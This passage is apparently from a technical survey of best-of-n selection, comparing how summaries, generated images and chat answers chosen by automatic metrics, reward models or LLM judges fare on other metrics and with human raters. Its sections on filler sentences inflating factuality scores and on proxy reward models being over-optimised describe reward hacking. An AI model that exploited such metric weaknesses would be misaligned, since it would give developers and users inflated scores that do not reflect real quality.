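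The experiments used three summarisation models (BART, PEGASUS and T5-Large) and several kinds of candidate pool. The sampled pool holds 16 summaries from epsilon sampling. The ordinary beam pool holds four or eight summaries from beam search. The diverse beam pool holds 16 from a version of beam search that penalises words already used by other candidates. The table gives averages over the three models.

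| Dataset and pool | FIZZ, baseline | FIZZ, chosen by FENICE | ROUGE-1, baseline | ROUGE-1, chosen by FENICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, sampled | 39.36 | 55.83 | 39.96 | 40.52 |
| CNN/DailyMail, ordinary beam | 72.28 | 73.52 | 36.44 | 36.54 |
| CNN/DailyMail, diverse beam | 68.44 | 68.89 | 36.37 | 35.69 |
| XSum, sampled | 16.91 | 28.84 | 38.27 | 38.67 |
| XSum, ordinary beam | 25.78 | 27.99 | 42.17 | 41.84 |
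| XSum, diverse beam | 25.05 | 33.23 | 41.78 | 37.96 |

On CNN/DailyMail, selecting summaries by FENICE raised FIZZ by 16 points in the sampled pool. In the diverse beam pool, it raised FIZZ by less than half a point and lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.7 points. A developer who tested only one of these pools would have judged FENICE either an excellent target metric or a useless one, depending on the pool.

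Much of this probably comes from the baseline, as in translation. The baseline is a random sample in the sampled pool, but in the beam pools it is the generator's preferred summary, which is harder to beat.

The candidates also need to vary, because both scores stay close to the baseline with the near-copies that ordinary beam search returns. The diversity penalty makes later candidates more varied but pushes them towards wording that is less probable under the generator. On XSum, choosing among these candidates by FENICE raised FIZZ by 8 points but lowered ROUGE-1 by nearly 4. Choosing by FIZZ instead lowered ROUGE-1 by 4.5, so most of the loss probably comes from not using the generator's top-ranked summary, rather than from anything specific to FENICE.

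The XSum rows make the cleaner comparison, because the CNN/DailyMail pools also differ in length. On CNN/DailyMail, T5-Large's summaries averaged 89 tokens when sampled and 21 with beam search. The averages for the beam-search pool are hard to interpret because very short summaries have less room for unsupported claims.

### Adding agreement between candidates

Soetedjo and colleagues had a further proposal, which they call ConSUM. They suspected that a metric which looks only at the article would miss some errors, and added a measure of how well each candidate agrees with other summaries by the same model. This second part is MBR decoding with MENLI, an entailment-based metric that compares two summaries. It works as follows:

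1. Generate 16 candidates, and sample 64 further summaries to serve as stand-ins for a reference.
2. Score each candidate against the article with FENICE or FIZZ.
3. Score each candidate against the 64 stand-ins with MENLI and take the average.
4. Put both scores on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.
5. Deliver the candidate with the highest value of 0.75 × agreement + 0.25 × consistency with the article.

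In the sampled pool on CNN/DailyMail, combining agreement with FENICE raised FIZZ from 39.36 to 52.44, slightly less than FENICE alone did. In the diverse beam pool, the combination lowered FIZZ from the baseline of 68.44 to 65.85, and agreement alone lowered it to 60.60. The combination slightly raised UniEval, a general quality metric, from 89.86 to 90.14.

Soetedjo and colleagues report significant gains on most factuality metrics. But three of those metrics are versions of MENLI, which had the most weight in selecting the summaries, so their gains are weak evidence of better factuality. The FENICE combination did not use FIZZ for selection, and whether FIZZ scores improved depends on the pool of candidate summaries.

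They then had crowd workers rate summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5, using BART's diverse beam pool.

| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.87 |
| Baseline | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.71 |
| Agreement alone | 4.74 | 4.31 | 4.66 |
| Agreement and FENICE | 4.87 | 4.30 | 4.73 |
| Agreement and FIZZ | 4.77 | 3.99 | 4.67 |

The combination with FENICE did best overall, but it led the baseline by only 0.08 in factuality and 0.11 in informativeness, which is weak evidence from 50 articles. The combination with FIZZ did worse than the baseline on all three scales. Agreement between workers was also weaker than the reported rank correlation of 0.70 suggests. Soetedjo and colleagues took the correlation between the two workers out of three who agreed most on each article, then averaged across articles. Choosing the closest pair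 raises the figure, and completely random rankings would average more than 0.3 by this method.

The workers didn't rate summaries chosen by FENICE alone, so it is unknown whether the 16-point rise in FIZZ, the largest transfer in the study, reflects a difference readers would notice.

### Choosing for relevance

A factuality score does not penalize a summary for what it leaves out. Under the entailment formula, a single sentence copied from the article scores close to 1, even if it is trivial. T5-Large's summaries illustrate the problem. Those selected by the agreement score were about a quarter as long in the diverse beam pool as in the sampled pool. Their FIZZ score was higher (76.5 versus 47.9), but their ROUGE-1 was lower (about 24 versus 40.8). Length may not fully explain the higher FIZZ score, since Soetedjo and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of claims in a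 BART summary and its factuality score.

Developers can instead choose for relevance, but then they have no reference summary to compare candidates with when choosing. Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022), in *SummaReranker*, got around this by training a network to predict, from the article and a candidate, whether the candidate would have the best score in its pool. They trained versions for ROUGE and for two learned metrics: BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by meaning, and BARTScore, which is based on the probability a language model assigns to one text given the other.

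Ravaut and colleagues first measured how much better selection could improve scores. On CNN/DailyMail, the summary that beam search ranked first had an average ROUGE-1 of 44.2. Using the reference to pick the best of 15 candidates from diverse beam search raised the average to 54.3, and picking from 60 candidates produced by four decoding methods raised it to 57.7. They take the gap as a sign that existing models could do much better. Some of that potential is surely real, but luck also raises these best-possible scores. A reference is one of many acceptable summaries, and with 60 attempts a generator is likely to match some of the reference writer's choices of content and wording. A reader might not find the matching candidate any better than the others.

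The trained reranker recovered about a quarter of the gap. It raised ROUGE-1 from 44.6 to 46.9 with 15 candidates from diverse beam search. Ravaut and colleagues compared training targets using 30 candidates from two decoding methods. BARTScore values are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Reranker trained on | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (beam search) | 44.23 | 41.21 | 87.39 | −2.78 |
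| ROUGE | 47.16 | 43.87 | 87.74 | −2.71 |
| BERTScore and BARTScore | 45.00 | 41.93 | 87.56 | −2.55 |

Both rerankers raised all four scores, but the gains carried over between metrics less than the metrics' overall correlations would suggest. Across beam-search summaries, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.977 with ROUGE-L, 0.858 with BERTScore and 0.662 with BARTScore. The reranker trained on ROUGE improved BARTScore by only 30% as much as the other reranker did, and the other improved ROUGE-1 by only 26% as much as the ROUGE-trained one. One likely reason is that the correlations also reflect differences between articles, which don't matter when choosing among summaries of the same article.

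BERTScore ended up higher when the reranker was trained on ROUGE than when it was trained on BERTScore itself. This can happen because the reranker only predicts the metric, and BERTScore may be hard to predict.

The human evaluation measured factuality, although the reranker had been trained for relevance. For 50 articles per dataset, three graduate students compared the reranked summary with the top beam-search summary and chose the more faithful one. They preferred the reranked summary in 49% of cases on CNN/DailyMail and the original in 32%, with the rest tied. On XSum, they preferred the reranked summary in 30% of cases and the original in 28%. The result was clearest on Reddit posts, where they preferred the reranked summary in 58% of cases. Choosing for relevance therefore didn't make summaries less faithful, and may have made them more so, even though the reranker selected summaries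 with more new wording on CNN/DailyMail and Reddit.

### Whether the two goals conflict

The best-known evidence for a conflict comes from training rather than selection. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) took models that could already summarise long scientific and medical documents and trained them further on sets of better and worse summaries. They trained some models to favour relevant summaries, as measured by ROUGE and BERTScore against the reference, and others to favour faithful ones, as measured by three metrics that compare the summary with its source. The table averages over the many ways they built these sets, and shows changes from the model before the extra training, measured in standard deviations.

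| Dataset | Trained for relevance: relevance | Trained for relevance: faithfulness | Trained for faithfulness: relevance | Trained for faithfulness: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | +0.211 | +0.104 | −0.094 | +0.237 |
| Chemical | +0.044 | −0.040 | −0.085 | +0.072 |
| Biomedical | +0.027 | +0.001 | −0.023 | +0.089 |

Training for faithfulness reduced relevance on all three datasets, and eight of the nine ways of building the training sets lowered it on average. Training for relevance did not reduce faithfulness overall. Adams and colleagues call the trade-off inconclusive. They suspect that faithfulness rose with relevance training because the model's own summaries, which served as training examples, copy a lot from the source, so the trained models copied more too.

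Part of the loss in relevance may come from how the training sets were built. For faithfulness, the good examples were the human reference and paraphrases of it, and the bad examples were copies of the reference with a few names, numbers or phrases changed. These altered copies share nearly all their words with the reference, so they scored higher on relevance than the correct paraphrases. A model that learns to favor the paraphrases over the altered copies will lose ROUGE points even if its summaries cover the same content.

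Trained chemists then read three models' summaries of 25 chemistry papers, marked the errors and ranked the summaries by relevance, with 1 as the best.

| Model | Errors per summary | Average relevance rank |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 3.24 | 2.04 |
| Most relevant, by the metrics | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| Most faithful, by the metrics | 1.90 | 2.12 |

Errors fell by about 40%, and the loss of relevance was tiny by comparison. If the chemists had ranked the three summaries of each paper at random, the average ranks of two models would typically have differed by about 0.28, more than any difference in the last column. These ratings support the claim that training for faithfulness works, but they're too few to establish that it reduces relevance.

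Adams and colleagues also trained on sets of summaries in which the more relevant ones were mostly also the more faithful. Relevance improved by 0.049 and faithfulness by 0.151 on average. The relevance gain was about half that from ordinary training for relevance, so the method reduced the trade-off but did not remove it.

In these studies and the selection experiments, choosing or training for relevance did little harm to factuality, while choosing or training for factuality sometimes reduced relevance. The reduction was often small, and flawed references or a strong baseline could explain part of it. The clearest evidence of a loss of relevance in human evaluations is the lower informativeness that Wan and colleagues found on CNN/DailyMail, where there were almost no factual errors left to remove.

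### Sentences that raise the score without adding facts

Text that has nothing to do with the errors in a summary can also raise its factuality score. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics, including QuestEval, UniEval, the entailment-based SummaC and a prompt that asks GPT-4o-mini to rate a summary's consistency with its source.

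Ramprasad and Wallace used pairs of summaries in which people had corrected the factual errors with as few changes as possible. A good metric should score the corrected version higher, and its score should not change when the original is edited harmlessly. QuestEval's scores did not change meaningfully with the corrections. Appending a random sentence from the source to the uncorrected summary raised its score disproportionately on four of the six metrics, often by as much as an actual correction did.

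The entailment formula shows how this can happen. The summary with sentence scores of 0.9 and 0.3 averaged 0.6. Adding a sentence copied from the article, which scores 1, raises the average to 0.73, even though the sentence that scored 0.3 is still there.

Even sentences with no factual content raised summaries' scores on some metrics. Ramprasad and Wallace appended stock phrases to summaries and scored the phrases by themselves. Scores from the entailment-based and specially trained metrics rose markedly, often by more than the difference between a less factual summarisation model and a more factual one. The GPT-based score hardly changed.

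These manipulations were deliberate, and they don't affect a developer who chooses from a fixed pool if the generator never writes such sentences. The models in the CNN/DailyMail and XSum experiments were trained on news summaries, where filler is rare. The risk is greater with chat models, which often begin or end a summary with a general remark about the text. If only some candidates contain such a remark, selection by a metric with this weakness will tend to favor those candidates.

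Copying is a subtler version of the same problem, and it can occur in any pool. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human factuality labels from surface features such as word overlap. All six metrics did well on summaries that the classifier judged correctly and much worse on those it got confidently wrong. A metric that relies on such features will favour candidates that stay close to the article's wording. These candidates are often more accurate, and Wan and colleagues found that their more faithful methods also copied more. But the metric will be least reliable for choosing between two free paraphrases when one of them gets a fact wrong.

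The GPT-based score has a different weakness, because the model's own knowledge can override the article. Ramprasad and Wallace tested it on articles that they expected to agree with what the model had learned, and on altered versions that contradicted that knowledge. It rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original articles and in 3.1% with the altered ones, where the unsupported summary was true in the real world. The rate is still low, but the errors would fall on articles that report something new or surprising, where a reader depends most on the summary.

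## Images chosen for beauty, for match to the prompt or for general preference

A picture can be attractive or match the user's prompt, and it can have either quality without the other. Image researchers have a separate automatic score for each, and a third kind of score that is meant to predict which picture people would prefer overall.

### Seeds and three ways to score a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt. If the sampler adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the finished picture for a given prompt. Developers can therefore build a pool of candidates by running the same prompt with many random seeds.

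Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, chose among such pools with three metrics:

- The Aesthetic score predicts how people would rate a picture's visual quality, from 0 to 10. It is a small linear model on top of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. It ignores the prompt.
- CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt. CLIP turns each of them into a vector, and the score is 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, or 0 if the cosine is negative.
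- ImageReward predicts general preference. Its developers trained it on human ratings and rankings that covered match to the prompt, visual quality and harmlessness. Its scores can be negative.

They also tried an ensemble of all three, which averages ranks like the translation ensembles.

### The grid for FLUX.1-dev

Ma and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters. For each of the 200 prompts in the DrawBench benchmark, they generated about 96 pictures and kept the one that scored best on each metric. The baseline was a single random picture. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model that accepts images, graded the results out of 100.

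| Chosen by | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one picture) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing images by either Aesthetic or CLIPScore lowered the score on the other. Because the baseline is a random sample, the size of these losses relative to the gains gives a rough estimate of the correlation between the two metrics within a prompt. Aesthetic rose by 0.59 when it was used to choose the images and fell by 0.11 when CLIPScore was used, a loss equal to 19% of the gain. For CLIPScore, the corresponding loss was 18% of the gain. Both ratios suggest a correlation of about −0.2, even though the two metrics use the same CLIP network to analyse the picture.

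By the same reasoning, ImageReward has a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 with CLIPScore and almost none with Aesthetic. Ma and colleagues expected ImageReward to capture some of what both of the others measure. The grid supports this for match to the prompt, but hardly at all for beauty. (Changes of 0.02 in Aesthetic or ImageReward are small enough to be chance with 200 prompts.)

These three correlations also predict the last row fairly well. If the ensemble is treated as an average of three standardised scores, it should achieve 46% of Aesthetic's own gain, 63% of CLIPScore's and 75% of ImageReward's. It achieved 46%, 55% and 72%. The predicted rise in the grade is 3.5 points, and the actual rise was 3.9. The ensemble's lead over the single metrics is therefore about as large as expected from averaging three scores that each correlate with the grade but only weakly with each other.

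### Why the overall grade still rose

Ma and colleagues suggest that Aesthetic favours highly stylised pictures that stray from the prompt, while CLIPScore favours pictures that match the prompt literally but look worse. The grade still rose because choosing by Aesthetic lowered the CLIPScore by only about 3%, and choosing by CLIPScore lowered the Aesthetic score by only about 2%. Both metrics can still be positively related to overall quality despite this conflict. Selection also returns only pictures that the generator could have produced anyway, whereas training a generator heavily on either score can make its pictures collapse into one high-scoring type.

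The grader may also have been generous to stylised pictures. Its instructions asked for marks on five aspects, and Ma and colleagues break these down for the ensemble with 64 candidates:

| Aspect | One picture | Best of 64 by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy to the prompt | 89.35 | 93.83 |
| Originality | 67.58 | 75.38 |
| Visual quality | 93.00 | 93.57 |
| Internal consistency | 97.04 | 97.04 |
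| Emotional resonance | 73.99 | 79.34 |

Originality and emotional resonance account for about 70% of the total rise. A user who wants a plain picture of four dogs may care about neither. Visual quality barely changed, although one of the three metrics in the ensemble was included to measure it.

The main limitation is that the grader is a model, not a person. Although it wasn't used to choose the pictures, it may share errors with the metrics that were. The study has no human ratings that could show whether it does.

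### A benchmark that only checks the prompt

The second benchmark, T2I-CompBench, tests whether a picture has the right colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. A model that answers questions about images checks the first three, and an object detector checks positions and numbers. Ma and colleagues used 1,800 prompts and 64 candidates for each. These are four of the six categories:

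| Chosen by | Colour | Texture | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7692 | 0.6287 | 0.2429 | 0.6167 |
| Aesthetic | 0.7618 | 0.5826 | 0.2593 | 0.6159 |
| CLIPScore | 0.8009 | 0.7005 | 0.2988 | 0.6457 |
| ImageReward | 0.8303 | 0.7364 | 0.3151 | 0.6789 |
| Ensemble | 0.8204 | 0.7197 | 0.3043 | 0.6623 |

Selecting images by Aesthetic lowered the texture score from 0.6287 to 0.5826. Selecting by ImageReward scored higher than selecting by the ensemble in all six categories, although the ensemble had come first with the language-model grader. Aesthetic made up a third of the ensemble's vote, which helped when the grade included originality and mood but not when it covered only content. Adding a metric to an ensemble helps only if that metric is related to the quality the developer wants.

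CLIPScore's gains on this benchmark were about half to three quarters as large as ImageReward's in every category, so Ma and colleagues understate them by calling them marginal.

### The same metrics with a different kind of generator

In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) repeated the DrawBench experiment with Infinity-2B. This model builds a picture from tokens, as a language model builds a text. It works through 13 scales from coarse to fine, and the variety comes from random sampling of the tokens. They varied the size of the pool:

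| Chosen by | Pictures | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic | 54 | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Aesthetic | 390 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| CLIPScore | 54 | 5.91 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| CLIPScore | 390 | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| ImageReward | 54 | 6.06 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| ImageReward | 390 | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |

Aesthetic and CLIPScore again lowered each other, so the conflict isn't peculiar to FLUX or to diffusion models. This time Aesthetic also lowered ImageReward.

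Most of the losses had already appeared with 54 candidates. For normally distributed scores, going from 54 to 390 candidates should increase every gain or loss by about 30%. When each metric selected the images, the gain in its own score grew by 31% for Aesthetic and 23% for ImageReward. These averages show no sign of a sudden change in the relation between the metrics.

Selecting by Aesthetic can yield an image that omits part of the prompt. For "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", the picture chosen from 390 candidates was attractive but had no ring. Selecting by the other metrics gave pictures that included the ring but had badly drawn hands.

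Riise and colleagues also tested LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter language model that takes images as input. It was fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. With 195 candidates, choosing by ImageReward raised the score for positions only from 0.26 to 0.27, while choosing by LLaVA-OneVision raised it to 0.36. For colour, shape and texture, choosing by ImageReward gave scores 0.02 higher than choosing by LLaVA-OneVision. ImageReward had done much better on positions with FLUX, so how well a metric works for selection depends partly on the generator. LLaVA-OneVision takes 500 milliseconds per picture, and ImageReward takes 25.

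### When ImageReward chooses and evaluates

Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Flash-BoN*, sped up best-of-n by generating many drafts that take little compute, choosing one and finishing only that one at full quality. Using Wan 2.1, a small generator with 1.3 billion parameters, they tested how gains carry over between metrics. They used ImageReward, HPSv3 (another model of human preference) and VQAScore, which is the probability a question-answering model assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether the picture matches the prompt.

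Without selection, pictures had an average ImageReward of 0.331. Choosing by ImageReward raised the average to about 1.22. Choosing by HPSv3 raised it to only about 0.65 (36% of that gain), and choosing by VQAScore raised it to only about 0.59 (29%).

In Rawal and colleagues' heat map of selection metrics against evaluation metrics, the gains are largest where the two are the same, at 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. They read the 270% as a sign that ImageReward is unusually easy to over-optimise, but the percentage is a poor guide because ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary. The FLUX score rose by 0.61, which is only 63% of its higher baseline. A percentage would be meaningless for a generator whose baseline is below zero.

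Their better evidence is that the ImageReward score reached 1.22 within the first batch of candidates and then stayed flat for the rest of the 300 seconds allowed per prompt. They suspect that selecting by ImageReward leads early to a narrow group of preferred pictures with nearly the same score. But with Infinity-2B the score kept rising up to 390 pictures, so the plateau may have more to do with the generator they used, or with the use of drafts, than with the metric.

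They also give an example in which the metric is plainly wrong. The prompt asked for a plate with two apples and no banana. ImageReward chose a picture with a banana and scored it far above the pictures the other metrics chose. A developer who evaluated the results with ImageReward would have counted this as the biggest success.

Rawal and colleagues recommend general vision-language models as judges because selecting images with them improved every evaluation metric, by 6% to 14%. These gains were consistent but not large. On ImageReward, even a 14% gain over the baseline is less than 0.05 points. Selecting images by HPSv3 or VQAScore raised ImageReward far more, although both are separate metrics from it.

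Ties in the judge's scores may be part of the reason. The judge gave whole-number scores out of 10, and for more than 80% of prompts several candidates shared the top score. For roughly 30% of prompts, at least 20 did. Having the judge compare the leading candidates in pairs gave better results on all three metrics than using the scores alone.

### What people saw

In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, Guimarães and Perona (2026) provide human judgments of pictures chosen by ImageReward. According to the project page, 249 online annotators judged only whether each picture matched its prompt, with three annotators per picture. The table compares a single picture with the best of four for three versions of Stable Diffusion, from oldest to newest. GenEval checks the content with an object detector, and the last column gives the share of pictures that most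 annotators accepted.

| Generator | Pictures | ImageReward | GenEval | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 1 | −0.159 | 0.434 | 43.1% |
| SD 1.5 | 4 | 0.655 | 0.542 | 59.4% |
| SDXL | 1 | 0.431 | 0.529 | 53.1% |
| SDXL | 4 | 1.098 | 0.629 | 68.2% |
| SD 3.5 | 1 | 1.045 | 0.713 | 78.7% |
| SD 3.5 | 4 | 1.336 | 0.747 | 83.1% |

ImageReward's gains carried over to human judgments here. The improvements for the two older generators are far too large to be due to chance. SD 3.5, the better generator, gained less, as in translation. Its gain of 4.4 percentage points is also less certain, with a standard error of about 2.4 points if the two sets are treated as independent samples.

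Choosing from four candidates is a mild test. If scores are normally distributed, selection from 96 is about 2.4 times as strong, and the banana example suggests that some mistakes will appear only in larger pools. The annotators also didn't judge beauty or overall appeal, so we don't know whether people would agree with the language-model grader that pictures chosen by Aesthetic are better overall.

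### Better pictures, less variety

All the scores so far apply to one picture at a time. Selection can improve every picture in a set and still make the set worse if the chosen pictures are too alike.

Ma and colleagues found this with SiT-XL, a model that draws a picture for a given category from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They chose the picture that an image classifier, built on CLIP or on a similar network called DINO, most strongly assigned to the requested category. They then evaluated large sets of chosen pictures with four measures:

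- Inception Score, which rewards pictures that a separate classifier recognises with confidence, kept rising with the number of candidates.
- Precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real photographs, also rose.
- Recall, the share of real photographs that the generated set covers, fell.
- FID, which compares the average and the spread of image features with those of real photographs, got worse beyond a certain number of candidates.

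Selecting pictures by score can quickly reduce variety. Suppose half of a model's husky pictures show only the head and half show the whole dog. Within each group the classifier's scores follow a normal curve, and the average for heads is one standard deviation higher. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring picture out of every 16, 86% of the kept pictures will show only a head. Each may be an excellent picture of a husky, so someone who wants a single picture loses nothing, but the lack of variety is a problem for someone who needs a varied set, for example to train another model.

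Held-out metrics that score pictures one by one can't detect this loss. Ma and colleagues showed that selection can avoid it by using a score for the whole set. They started with 1,024 random pictures, then repeatedly added the batch that gave the set the lowest FID against the real photographs. FID improved as the number of candidates grew. However, they used FID for both selection and evaluation, and the method requires statistics on real pictures of the right kind, which a developer may not have.

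In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal and colleagues noticed a similar narrowing with ImageReward, which tended to choose images in one style whatever the prompt. They base this on looking at examples and did not measure variety among the chosen images.

Across five generation methods and three generators, more varied pools of candidates tended to have higher final scores for match to the prompt, with a correlation of 0.75. Some of the methods repeatedly discarded weak candidates partway through generation and branched from the strong ones, which left pools of near-copies. These methods also produced fewer candidates in the time allowed, so the correlation can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of a larger pool.

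## Chat answers chosen by a judge or a reward model

A question to a chat model usually has many acceptable answers and no reference to compare them with, so developers choose among answers with a reward model or a language-model judge. The main difficulty with a small pool is that the answers are often too similar for the judge to tell apart. With a very large pool, the judge or reward model may badly overrate the highest-scoring answers.

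### Four answers to each of 5,000 prompts

Landesberg tested a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat models. Each prompt had a small pool of four answers, three from Llama-3.3-70B (one of them generated under different instructions) and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100.

Each answer also had a reference quality label between 0 and 1. Landesberg took these labels from the existing data. The results therefore show how well the judge agrees with the labels, which may contain errors.

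GPT-5's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 overall, but only at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation was between prompts (74% for the scores and 81% for the labels), so differences between answers to the same prompt contribute only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47.

To measure what the judge's choices are worth, Landesberg uses recovery, the share of the possible improvement that selection achieves:

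recovery = (average label of the chosen answers − average label of random answers) / (average label of the best answers − average label of random answers).

Suppose four answers have labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages about 0.74. A judge that picks the first answer has a recovery of 100% on this prompt, and a judge that ties all four has a recovery of 0% on average. Picking the second-best answer gives −27%, because its label of 0.70 is below the four-answer average.

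GPT-5's recovery over all prompts was 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The within-prompt correlation predicts a result close to this. For normally distributed scores without ties, the gain in quality is proportional to that correlation, which is 1 for a perfect judge, so recovery should equal it whatever the number of candidates. That gives 27% for GPT-5, somewhat more than it achieved. The prediction also works fairly well for five other judges that Landesberg tested on about 500 of the prompts:

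| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini differ little, but GPT-5.2 is far ahead of all the others. Its lead over GPT-5 is surprisingly wide for two models in the same series. GPT-5.2 may be a better judge, or some of its errors may match errors in the labels.

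Rescaling a judge's scores doesn't help it choose better answers, because the ranking stays the same. When Landesberg recalibrated all five judges this way, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

Easy comparisons can also make a judge look better than it is. The data included a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model had written to be unhelpful. Adding these answers raised GPT-5's overall correlation to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the four serious answers.

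The four answers came from different models or instructions, whereas best-of-n usually draws them all from one generator. Landesberg also tested selection from a single generator, using four samples from Llama-3.3-70B for each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 provided the labels. The within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%. Choosing among one model's answers is plausibly harder, since they tend to be more alike, but 24 prompts are too few to establish this.

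### Ties and direct comparison

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but gave only about 20 different ones. As a result, 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had equal scores, though only 16.1% had equal labels. At least two answers almost always shared the top score, so the final choice was partly random.

A judge can avoid many ties by comparing two answers directly. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which answer was better and allowing it to call a tie:

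| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 scored some pairs of answers equally even though the labels ranked one answer above the other. When it compared those answers directly, it nearly always preferred one, and 78.5% of its preferences agreed with the labels, so direct comparison evidently detected differences that the scores missed. The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, but both methods judged the same pairs.

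It's less clear that direct comparison helps with more than two answers. Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini compare all six pairs among four answers for 100 prompts. Recovery was 12.3%, against 26.2% with separate scores, and the comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons on 40 prompts (68.6% against 79.8%). But its 79.8% with separate scores is far above the 21.0% it achieved on 5,000 prompts, so this small test is weak evidence of what to expect elsewhere.

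Another way to reduce ties is to score each answer several times and average the results. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of those ties were between answers that the judge couldn't rank reliably. Landesberg estimates that rescoring only the two leading answers, and only when their scores are close, would achieve most of this gain with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

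### What happens as the pool grows

The first experiments with much larger pools used summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) chose from up to 2,048 summaries by ROUGE or by one of three reward models. They regarded best-of-n as a test of the metric, since choosing by a good metric should yield outputs that people like. Choosing by ROUGE gave worse summaries than choosing by their reward models, and quality began to fall at a much smaller pool size.

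Human ratings are too expensive for mapping this decline in detail. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the truth:

1. Take a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model.
2. Have it label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score.
3. Train smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these labels. They have between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
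4. Draw n answers from a chat model, choose one by its proxy score and record its gold score.

They described the result with a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the generator's ordinary ones, which they calculated from n as log n − (n−1)/n. The average gain in gold score is then

R(d) = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data for each proxy. The first term, a × d, is roughly what selection with normally distributed errors would give. The second term, b × d², is small at first but grows faster, and eventually pulls the curve down.

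The slope of the curve, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain peaks at a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b. Because KL is the square of d, KL at that point is four times its value at the peak.

The number of candidates grows exponentially with KL, so the decline can be very slow. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Candidates | d | Gain in gold score |
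|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With this proxy, a developer gets 79% of the best possible gain from 16 candidates and loses only 7% of the best possible gain by going far past the peak. With a worse proxy, where b was 0.5, the gain would peak at 0.5 with about 6 candidates and disappear at about 150.

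Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000. This was a real prediction, but KL rose only from about 6 to 10, so the range was smaller than the pool sizes make it seem.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, and training proxies on more comparisons also raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger chat model gained less from selection, as larger models did in translation and image generation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller model's.

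The gold model is the weak point of this design. It's a language model from the same family as the proxies, so it may share errors with them that people wouldn't make. It's also an imperfect measure of what people want, and the experiment doesn't account for this.

### How much preference data a large pool needs

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their argument has two parts:

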